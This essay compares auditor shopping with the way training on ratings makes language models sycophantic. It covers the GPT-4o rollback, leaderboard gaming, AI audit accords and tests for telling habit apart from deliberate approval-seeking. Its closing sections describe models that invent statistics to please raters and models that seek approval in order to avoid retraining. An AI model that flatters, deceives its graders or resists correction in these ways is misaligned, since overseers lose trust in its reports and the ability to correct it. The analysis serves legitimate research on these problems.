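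To measure how often scores favour agreement, they took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

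They then tested whether this difference predicts the effect of selection. They used best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. This sorts the answers without changing the model. As N increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the scores had favoured agreement and fell on the other prompts. The researchers had instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting answers used to measure the scores, so those answers may not have been typical of what a model writes without such instructions. But this is less of a worry because the measurement predicted the direction of change in answers that another model wrote without them.

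These results show that sorting answers by score can make a model's output more sycophantic even though the model isn't trying to please anyone. Shapira and colleagues report that a policy trained against a reward model was also more sycophantic than the version it started from. That is consistent with the same explanation, but ordinary training involves more than sorting.

### Who selects whom

The arithmetic for auditors and answers is the same, but the selection acts on different things.

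| | Auditor shopping | Training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is judged | A company, through its accounts | A model, through its answers |
| Judge | The auditor | The rater, or a reward model |
| What gets replaced | The auditor | The answers |
| What usually stays | The company | The rater |
| How verdicts become too favourable | Clients collect around lenient auditors | Answers collect where the rater is lenient |

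"Auditor shopping" is a misleading name for what happens when a model learns to please its raters, because a model cannot dismiss a strict rater the way a company shopping for an opinion replaces its auditor. Raters also do not lose work to colleagues for giving a model low scores.

A closer match from auditing would be a company that keeps the same auditor for many years. Each year the auditor objects to some of its accounting choices, and the company drops those and repeats the rest. Eventually most of the errors left in its accounts will be of kinds this auditor does not catch, even if the auditor is as strict as ever and the managers sincerely believe they have been learning to do their accounts properly. None of the studies of auditor switching would detect this, because the company never changes auditors.

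Strictness helps less against this kind of drift than against auditor shopping. If every auditor in a market is strict, a company can't switch to a lenient one. But even a very strict rater probably judges some things less well than others, and training can shift a model's answers towards those weaknesses.

### Updates with a direction

The reweighting formula describes an ideal result. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, a 2026 paper that rederives the formula, notes that common training methods only approximate the objective behind it. Korbak and colleagues add that the model may have no parameter setting that produces the ideal probabilities exactly. Training also works differently from a market, which can only sort the auditors it already has.

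Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the Price equation to connect the two routes. In a population, the effect of selection on a trait is the amount of variation in the trait multiplied by the slope of success against the trait. In a market, that slope appears only in the differences in success between auditors who already differ in the trait. If the members of a population became more and more alike, the slope would approach a gradient, which is the rate at which success would change if one member's trait changed slightly. Gradient descent uses this rate directly, so it needs only one model.

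An auditor that worked out how its warning rate affected its income, and then lowered that rate, would be acting with intent. In training, a program outside the model does the equivalent calculation. Developers set up the program to raise scores, but they need not want any particular behaviour that raises them. So an update can push the model towards a behaviour that neither the model nor the developer intends.

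*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows how much the direction matters. In its experiment, a small model learned an artificial language with 20 symbols, each of which can expand into a longer string. The model then had to reduce a long string back to a given symbol. It got a reward of 1 if its steps were in the right format and ended with the right symbol, even if the steps in between were invalid.

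They compared two ways of training on this reward. One, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them, which is close to plain sorting. The other, called GRPO, compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A feature therefore becomes more common if it appears more often in successes than in failures.

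Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving, especially on hard problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute much of this to invalid steps. A successful attempt may contain a pointless or invalid step, and a model that imitates the whole attempt learns that step too. GRPO tends to make such steps less likely because they are also common in failed attempts. Models trained with either method tried plenty of shortcuts, but most of those tried after rejection fine-tuning were invalid.

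Selectivity helped in this task because the reward was hard to earn with bad reasoning. With a human rater, the same comparison would presumably pick out whatever distinguishes approved answers from rejected ones. If that were a confident tone, training could strengthen the tone and drop the incidental features that had come with it. A directed method should therefore find a rater's weaknesses faster than plain sorting would, and retain fewer incidental features.

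### Lessons that spread to new cases

When a strict auditor loses a client, other auditors do not become more lenient as a result. In a language model, however, all answers depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of many others, including answers to prompts not used in training. The reweighting formula omits this effect because it adjusts each answer's probability according to that answer's own score.

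Abdulsalam and colleagues found an example when they repeated their experiment with Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, on the task of simplifying logical circuits. GRPO again led to shortcuts that combine several steps into one. The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not succeed by memorising strings. It also applied one shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required, and got it right on 7 of 9 test circuits. The starting model used no shortcuts that it had not been shown.

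That new shortcut closely resembled the ones the model had practised, so the experiment shows that learned behaviour can spread to similar cases, but not how far. If training on approval works similarly, a model rewarded for praising users' poems might also become more agreeable about their business plans. This could happen without any rater approving a flattering answer about business, and a developer who looked only at the training prompts would not see the change.

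### Whether training produces anything new

A market can only sort the auditors it has, so the warning rate in the example could not fall below 10 per cent. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning is limited in the same way. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so in principle all the effects of reinforcement learning could count as sorting, although an answer that would appear once in a trillion attempts is absent for practical purposes. Li and Liu therefore use the term "accessible support" for what a model can produce within a realistic number of attempts, and they distinguish training that reweights behaviour inside that range from training that extends it.

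Most of the experiments use mathematical problems, where a computer can check the answer. They measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more common, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for large k stays about the same. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported this pattern and concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths were all already present in the models they started from.

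Several later results agree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a test, costing about three dollars, on a model with 14 billion parameters. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points, but with 64 attempts the original model solved more problems than the trained one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. Longer training did modestly improve reasoning.

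*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the limit. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all get the average reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. There is no variation to select from, as in a market where all auditors are alike. Across five models, ordinary training of this kind lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. When the researchers first showed each model a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of its ability, and then trained it as usual, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the original models.

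The artificial language gives the clearest counterexample, because its designers knew everything the model had seen. The hardest problems took more steps than the model had room to write out, so it could solve them only with shortcuts. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned, for example, to turn "bae" directly into "a" instead of first turning "ae" into "c" and then "bc" into "a". These shortcuts overtook ordinary steps only after about 12,500 training rounds, which may be why shorter training runs produce nothing new.

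GRPO was less successful in the circuit experiment. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems within 16 attempts at four increasing levels of difficulty, each with 40 problems. The starting model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts.

The shortcuts depended on patterns in the original training data. When the researchers changed that data so that reducing steps seldom followed one another, shortcuts never became established, even in a version where such steps were about as frequent overall. Training seems to have built new procedures out of habits the model already had. This goes beyond sorting complete answers, but it is far from inventing something with no basis in the model's earlier experience.

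All of these experiments used checkable answers, and ratings may work differently. A reward model's scores can take any value, so a group of bad answers will rarely tie, and training will still push the policy towards whichever bad answer scores best. The obstacle that Cai and colleagues describe should therefore matter less for ratings, and a policy might develop a new kind of convincing error in small steps.

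If training only reweights answers, a developer should be able to get a fair preview of the errors it will amplify by sampling the starting model many times and noting which errors its raters miss. If training can also build new behaviour, that preview will miss some of the errors that end up fooling raters. The evidence so far suggests that short training runs mostly reweight, and that new behaviour becomes more likely with longer training and the right conditions. None of this evidence bears on intent. The model that learned to shorten "bae" had found a procedure that worked, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it had an opinion about its reward.

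### Reward as a cause and as a goal

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a model trained with reward need not want it, although the word "reward" suggests otherwise. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and in this way "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The model need not represent the reward at all.

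Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot earns these rewards, its computations are about rubbish, bins and movement, so training strengthens those computations. It may later learn that the button exists and what it does, but its habits concern rubbish, and knowing about the button gives it no reason to press it. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that, if it could have only one, would reliably choose the reward over completing the task.

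Turner argues that selecting models for getting a lot of reward need not produce models that seek reward. Evolution selected organisms for how many copies of their genes they left, yet it did not produce organisms that aim to leave copies. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably goes along with it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which a program was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game and learned to run to the right, where the coin always was.

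Applied to ratings, this argument supports much of the selection-only account. Agreement, confidence and praise correlate with approval, so a model could learn all three without having approval as a goal. But the argument does not rule out that goal. If a model that seeks approval and one that merely has agreeable habits give the same answers during training, they get the same scores, so selection cannot favour either. Turner has shown that selection for reward need not produce reward-seeking, but not how often it does.

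Turner's critics reply that a simple training method can produce a model that does track reward. Suppose a network must choose repeatedly between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarding lever sometimes changes. If the network receives its recent results as input, it can learn to switch levers after a few failures. It will keep doing so after training ends and its parameters are fixed, so its behaviour still follows the reward. Turner clarified in a later note that the essay covers only training methods in which the program does not plan ahead, but those methods can evidently produce a network that responds flexibly to reward, and perhaps one with aims of its own.

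The robot in Turner's example had its habits before it knew about the button, but a language model has been trained on text about rewards, raters and AI training before it receives any reward. Computations about what a grader would like could therefore contribute to high scores, and training would strengthen them along with the others that do. Turner acknowledges that starting from a language model changes the situation in ways the essay had not analysed.

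Experiments now suggest that this can happen. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, measured how far a model's behaviour shifts when its beliefs about what its grader prefers change. They tested an open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, and a version of it trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. According to Apollo Research, the average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 per cent in the unmodified model and 86 per cent in the modified one.

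The larger figure comes from a model that researchers trained to exploit its rewards. It shows that reinforcement learning can make a model attend to its grader, but not that ordinary training on ratings usually does. The figure for the unmodified model is harder to interpret, since a model might follow its grader's preferences to score well or because it takes them as a guide to what its developers want.

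## Where AI developers choose their own evaluators

An AI developer can replace a strict rater with a lenient one, which a language model in training cannot do. The developer chooses the raters, the reward model, the benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), the checks that a new version has to pass before release and, increasingly, the outside auditors. It can usually see which of these give favorable results and can change them between rounds of training, so it can shop for evaluators in the literal sense.

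Many of these choices are ordinary engineering. A team might train a policy against each of three reward models and keep the reward model whose policy scores best on a benchmark. The team has chosen an evaluator by its results, but it has to choose somehow, and the choice is only as good as the benchmark. Developers also have a reason to want strict evaluators, because their customers may find the faults that a lenient one misses. A company short of cash may not have that reason.

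### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of withdrawing it in April 2025, so the decision to release it is unusually well documented. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when the company tested them separately, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and the extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

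The company ran four kinds of checks before the release. Automated tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. Safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems.

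The expert testers had not identified the flaw either. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style. When OpenAI decided to go ahead, it had only impressions like these to weigh against the users' approval.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

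Two evaluators had given different verdicts on the same model, and the company followed the more favourable one. Researchers who study auditor switching can only estimate what another auditor would have concluded. In this case both verdicts are known, and later events supported the stricter one.

Neither account contains evidence of a plan to deceive, though a company would be unlikely to publish such a plan. The reasons the company gives are also respectable, since figures from real users normally deserve more weight than a few employees' vague feeling. But a developer that always reasoned this way would tend to release whatever trial users liked, including faults that its testers noticed but could not measure. Its models would become more flattering over time even if everyone involved wanted honest ones.

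The user trial was also a poor check on this update. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model trained to win approval should do well on those ratings whether or not its answers have improved.

The two accounts propose somewhat different remedies. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let more users test models before release. That could help if people come to regret taking a flatterer's advice, but it still relies on users' approval. In the second, OpenAI also promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. This addresses the mistake more directly, because it changes which evaluator prevails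 when evaluators disagree.

### Publishing the best of several scores

A developer can also keep the same evaluator and choose which of its results to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public website that opened in 2023. People enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use, and ranks the models by score. Companies advertise high ranks, and journalists report them.

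Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some providers had tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site under false names. In the first three months of 2025, Meta had 27 such versions on the main ranking, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. They found no such versions from academic laboratories. Providers did not have to publish results for versions they chose not to release.

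Several of the researchers, including the first author, worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. As a test, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operator that the copies were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

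Honest votes can still produce an inflated score if the provider publishes only the best one. Suppose a provider tests *N* identical copies, and each score equals the model's true score plus an independent random error, because each copy meets different voters and opponents. The errors average zero, so any one score is fair. But the copy with the highest score is usually one with a lucky error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, then:

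expected best score = true score + c × s

The factor *c* depends only on the number of copies. It is about 0.56 for two copies, 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The table shows the resulting inflation in points.

| Copies tested | s = 5 points | s = 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 |

The margins of error in Cohere's test, roughly 20 points either way, correspond to an *s* of about 10. A 20-point lead on the Arena's scale means voters should prefer the leading model only about 53 per cent of the time, but models near each other in the ranking are often separated by less than that.

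Arena, the ranking's operator, disputed much of this. It put the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect shrinks towards zero as new votes come in after release. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could test several versions. By its count, it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI.

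The operator seems to be right about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent gains from their own simulation, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The table would also give the operator's figure of 11 points if *s* were 5. The overlapping margins are a weaker defence, because a provider exploits exactly this kind of chance variation when it publishes its best result.

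The operator also has a good argument that a benchmark should help developers find their best model, since versions do differ in quality. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the random errors do too. The best score will then be about 28 points above the average version's true score, and on average half of that lead will be real. New votes will gradually remove the half that came from luck. Arena said that it would mark scores as provisional until a model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the provider had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. According to the table, a provider that tested only 10 could still gain 8 to 15 points from luck.

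Even the "real" half measures only what voters like. New votes cannot correct a bias that the voters share, just as new ratings in training cannot correct a bias that the raters share.

Testing on the site also gives providers data on what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. The researchers also ran an experiment in which they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 fixed prompts in the style of the Arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, while its performance on other tasks improved little. The operator replied that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not establish how human voters would respond. The result does suggest that a developer can adapt a model to one evaluator without making it much better in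 general.

The private testing is documented, but the selective publication is partly inferred. Singh and colleagues could not see the private versions' scores, so they did not show that Meta or Google released the highest-scoring version. Both companies may have weighed many other tests. Even so, the programmer Simon Willison was disappointed when the operator first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a provider releases. He said this missed the point, because a provider that can try dozens of versions and publish one score has an incentive to choose by that score.

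### Screening raters for agreement

Developers choose raters more openly, and agreement with the developer's own judgement has been one of the usual criteria. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI selected and hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt and flagged sensitive content, and researchers compared the results with their own, using 75 per cent agreement as a flexible threshold. The researchers also graded the candidates' sample answers to sensitive prompts and asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they could recognise.

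*Llama 2* (2023), by Touvron, Martin and colleagues, reports that Meta used similar tests. In one, candidates had to agree with the company's criteria on 80 per cent of the answers. OpenAI's 2025 account of the GPT-4o update describes its in-house testers as experienced model designers who have "internalized the Model Spec", the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Developers may judge automated evaluators in a similar way. Singh and colleagues, for example, justify using ArenaHard partly by its 98.6 per cent correlation with the Arena's ranking.

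Developers have good reason to screen contractors. Some click at random, misread the instructions or lack the knowledge to judge an answer, and their ratings would make the reward model worse. Most prompts have no answer key, so comparing a candidate's choices with those of people who know the task is one of the few practical tests of care and skill.

A low score can mean either carelessness or disagreement. Suppose the researchers pick the better of two answers 70 per cent of the time on a difficult type of question. A candidate who was always right would agree with them on 70 per cent of the pairs and miss a 75 per cent threshold, while one who shared all of their mistakes would score 100 per cent. The threshold works well where the researchers' judgement is good, but where their judgement is poor it excludes the people who could correct them.

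Screening the raters apparently did little to change the overall verdict on InstructGPT. The researchers also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers. These raters had not taken the screening test and had produced none of the training data, but they preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. They also agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the screened group. However, both groups came from the same narrow pool of contractors, and an average could hide disagreement on particular subjects.

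Screening raters for agreement with a developer's standards is different from screening them for leniency. A developer that kept the raters who gave its models the highest marks would clearly be shopping for evaluators, but neither the InstructGPT paper nor the Llama 2 paper describes anything like that. In the GPT-4o case, testers who had absorbed the company's rules liked the update less than ordinary users did, perhaps because those rules discourage sycophancy. Raters who share a developer's standards can be stricter than the public if the standards are strict, but they are least useful for finding faults in those standards.

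### Outside auditors

In September 2026 six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to submit to outside audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour in training and use;
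- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and said that their board committees would aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work.

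Each company therefore chooses and hires its own auditor, and presumably pays the fee. The board committee resembles the audit committees that Sarbanes-Oxley requires, but its stated role is to receive the auditor's reports. The companies have until 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place. They may therefore be able to decide both who audits them and part of what the auditor checks.

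The accord calls for independent assessments but, as Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO*, does not specify who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points open. There is also no new legal duty to announce a change of auditor, like the one Perma-Fix had when it dismissed BDO.

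Desai describes how a developer can get a favourable report without a lenient auditor. The two agree on a narrow scope, and the auditor tests only what the contract covers and honestly finds it satisfactory. Customers may then take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai recommends that auditors state what they left out, disclose commercial relationships before they start, and face independent review of their own work.

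Another auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. A thorough audit costs more, so careful firms could lose clients on price even if no client wanted a lenient verdict.

At least one developer had picked an evaluator before the accord. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, reported the choice of the consulting firm in September, as a first step in a plan by Anthropic's chief executive to slow down AI development. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight. A company that wanted to slow its own industry would have some reason to prefer a demanding evaluator, but as long as it chooses the evaluator, outsiders have to take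 its motives on trust.

People also disagree about which evaluators are neutral. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long campaigned about catastrophic risks from AI. A developer that avoided such an evaluator could sincerely say it wanted someone unbiased. If these evaluators were also the strictest, the developer would still end up with a more lenient one.

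Several proposals from 2026 would take some of the choice away from developers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. If one body tested every company's models, no company could switch to a more lenient tester. But the companies might still influence it together, especially if they funded and staffed it.

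The government could also do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that relies on a new market of private assessors. It suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. The framework also includes a compulsory pre-release test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. Developers could not shop for a different evaluator for this test, but the center might still be too weak or too slow to matter, because it could not block a release and the developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline.

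The Center for Democracy and Technology argues in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest compared with purely internal review. That is plausible even when the company picks the assessor, because an outside firm has its own reputation to protect. But the center also warns, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. That worry has some basis in financial auditing, where auditors chosen by their clients have often been lenient.

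The market for AI audits will probably resemble the one for credit ratings more than the one for company audits. There are only a handful of very large AI clients, so an auditor that worked for two of them could lose half its AI business by offending one. Clients will rarely switch auditors, which limits the effect of sorting, but the threat of a switch could be powerful. Judging by the evidence from Moody's and S&P, companies' influence on the auditors they already have is a greater danger than sorting.

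So far this is only an opportunity for shopping. In early December 2026 the deadline for hiring an auditor had not yet passed, and nothing on record shows that any of the six developers chose one because it expected leniency. Statistics exposed opinion shopping among thousands of companies, but six developers will not soon produce enough data for the same method. If they changed auditors at the rate of American companies in general, about 8 per cent a year, the six together would make roughly one change every two years. Finding out whether they are shopping will therefore require examining each decision separately, including what the previous auditor had found and who knew about it.

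## Telling learned pleasing apart from deliberate manipulation

A company's reasons for dropping an auditor sometimes come out in testimony or internal documents. It is harder to find out why a language model flatters its raters. Training on ratings may have shaped how the model explains itself when asked, along with its other answers. The reasoning that many models write before they answer may not match the computation that produces the answer. Watching the model's behavior may not reveal the reason either, because a model that flatters out of habit and one that flatters to get a high score may act identically throughout training.

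### Intent without consciousness

Many researchers avoid the word "intent" when they write about AI, partly because it seems to imply a mind, but we can define it without deciding whether a system is conscious. A system intends a behaviour to have an effect if it would act differently when it represented the behaviour as having no such effect. "Represents" means only that the system holds this information in some form and that its behaviour depends on it. A chess program that moves its queen out of danger meets this definition, because it would have made another move if its search had found no threat.

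Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a precise version of this idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been certain to cause the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, too. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would.

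For a model that can either flatter a rater or be frank, the condition is roughly:

value of flattery ≤ value of frankness, with approval fixed at what flattery would have earned

Suppose the model values approval at 1 and nothing else. Flattery wins approval 90 per cent of the time and frankness 60 per cent, so flattery is worth 0.9 and frankness 0.6. If frankness won approval whenever flattery would have, it would also be worth 0.9. This meets the condition, so the model flatters in order to win approval. A further requirement, that no smaller set of outcomes would meet the condition, excludes side effects, such as Alice's car, from an agent's intentions.

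Nobody can simply read a language model's values from its parameters, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, in which a researcher guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to the program that learned to run to the right in a video game instead of looking for the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it kept running, so it had not been trying to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course.

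They also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 gave its first answer to get the user to call for help.

The main objection to this test is that telling a model an outcome is certain can change other things too. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had made the translation in order to teach the user to make explosives. It seems more likely that the word "C-4" alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or made it put more weight on avoiding harm. Similarly, a model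 told that nobody will rate its answer may take this to mean that a casual answer will do.

The test can also miss intent. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their definition of intent if an agent always makes the best choice and drops a behaviour once it has no advantage. A trained model may not meet either condition. A model that flattered to win approval might keep flattering when approval was certain, because frankness would be no better.

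### When influence becomes manipulation

A model can intend to win approval without manipulating anyone. A doctor may explain a diagnosis carefully because she wants her patient to be satisfied. Ward and colleagues describe a program that recommends videos and wants the user to keep watching. It can do this by showing videos the user likes or addictive ones, and its intention is the same either way.

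Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four things that a definition of manipulation might take into account:

- incentives, or whether the system would earn more reward in training by changing people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences;
- intent;
- covertness, or how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them;
- harm.

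In their view, a definition that didn't require intent would be too broad. A system that tries actions at random might once mislead somebody covertly and harmfully and earn a reward by doing so, but this would be closer to an accident. They say a system has intent if we can understand it as engaged in "a reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour impacts some objective".

It is hard to decide when we can understand a system in this way, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody agrees on this. An observer could describe almost any successful behaviour as if the system had planned it. Researchers might look for planning inside the system, but its internal concepts may not match ours, so they might not recognise a plan to change someone's mind. Ward and colleagues propose their behavioural test partly to replace vague talk of systems that act "as if" they were pursuing something.

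Covertness is also harder to apply than it looks. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy but warns against tying it too closely to manipulation. A rater, for example, may know that models flatter people and still give flattering answers higher marks.

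Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, in which the deceiver intends someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Deception does not require a false statement. For example, someone who wants to keep a traveller off a flight could tell them about real plane crashes.

A workable definition is that a model deliberately manipulates a rater if it represents how an answer will affect the rater's judgement, gives the answer to have that effect, and relies on the rater not noticing something important. Flattery that meets only the last condition can still mislead people, but the model does not mislead them deliberately.

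### Four reasons to please a rater

Consider a model that supports wrong answers with invented statistics, which its raters never check. It might do this for at least four reasons:

- Fixed habit: raters rewarded answers that contained statistics, so the model now includes them for everyone.
- Cue-dependent habit: the model invents statistics when a prompt contains signs that went with easy approval in training, such as a user who sounds trusting. It does not represent anyone's judgement.
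- Approval-seeking: the model works out what the rater is likely to approve of, and invents statistics because it expects them to succeed.
- Approval as a means: the model has another aim, such as keeping its present values, and seeks approval because a low score would lead training to change it.

All four could produce the same answers in training and earn the same scores. The table shows how they should differ if circumstances change. It assumes that training has stopped, so the model's parameters stay fixed, and that the model knows about the change.

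| Reason | New rater with different tastes | Rater's blind spot removed | No rating expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | No change | No change, so the rater catches the errors | No change |
| Cue-dependent habit | Changes only if the cues change | Changes only if the cues change | No change while the cues remain |
| Approval-seeking | Adapts to the new tastes | Stops inventing statistics, and may look for another blind spot | Loses its reason to please |
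| Approval as a means | Adapts if approval still serves the other aim | Stops inventing statistics, and may look for another blind spot | Pursues the other aim directly, unless it suspects a hidden test |

Training has to stop first because further training could change any of these models. Even a model with a fixed habit would gradually adapt to a new rater's tastes, since the new ratings would reward different answers. A model that seeks approval could adapt as soon as it learned about the new rater.

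If a model was trained with many kinds of rater, it may have learned a separate response to the cues from each, and this habit can look like approval-seeking. A test should therefore use a new rater with a preference that no earlier rater had, such as for answers of exactly seven sentences. Even then, the model might treat a description of the rater's tastes as an instruction, since developers train models to follow instructions. Testers can check for this by having the user ask for one thing while the rater prefers another.

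Removing the rater's blind spot is a more direct test for manipulation. A researcher could tell the model that the rater now has software that checks every statistic. An approval-seeking model should then stop inventing statistics, but so might an obedient one that reads the message as a request for accuracy. To tell them apart, the researcher could separately tell the model that a human expert will check the statistics after the rating is final, and compare the results. Both messages suggest that accuracy matters, but only the first gives an approval-seeking model a reason to change.

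None of the three changes clearly separates a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to another aim. A researcher could instead offer a high score for plainly bad behaviour and tell the model that developers will later train the behaviour away. A model that cared only about its score should accept, while one protecting another aim should refuse, because accepting would lead to the retraining it wants to avoid. An honest model should also refuse, so a refusal would not show whether the model was honest or protecting another aim.

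A single model may also please people for several of these reasons. For example, it might be polite to everyone out of habit but, when writing code, work out what the grader will check.

### How selection can produce an aim

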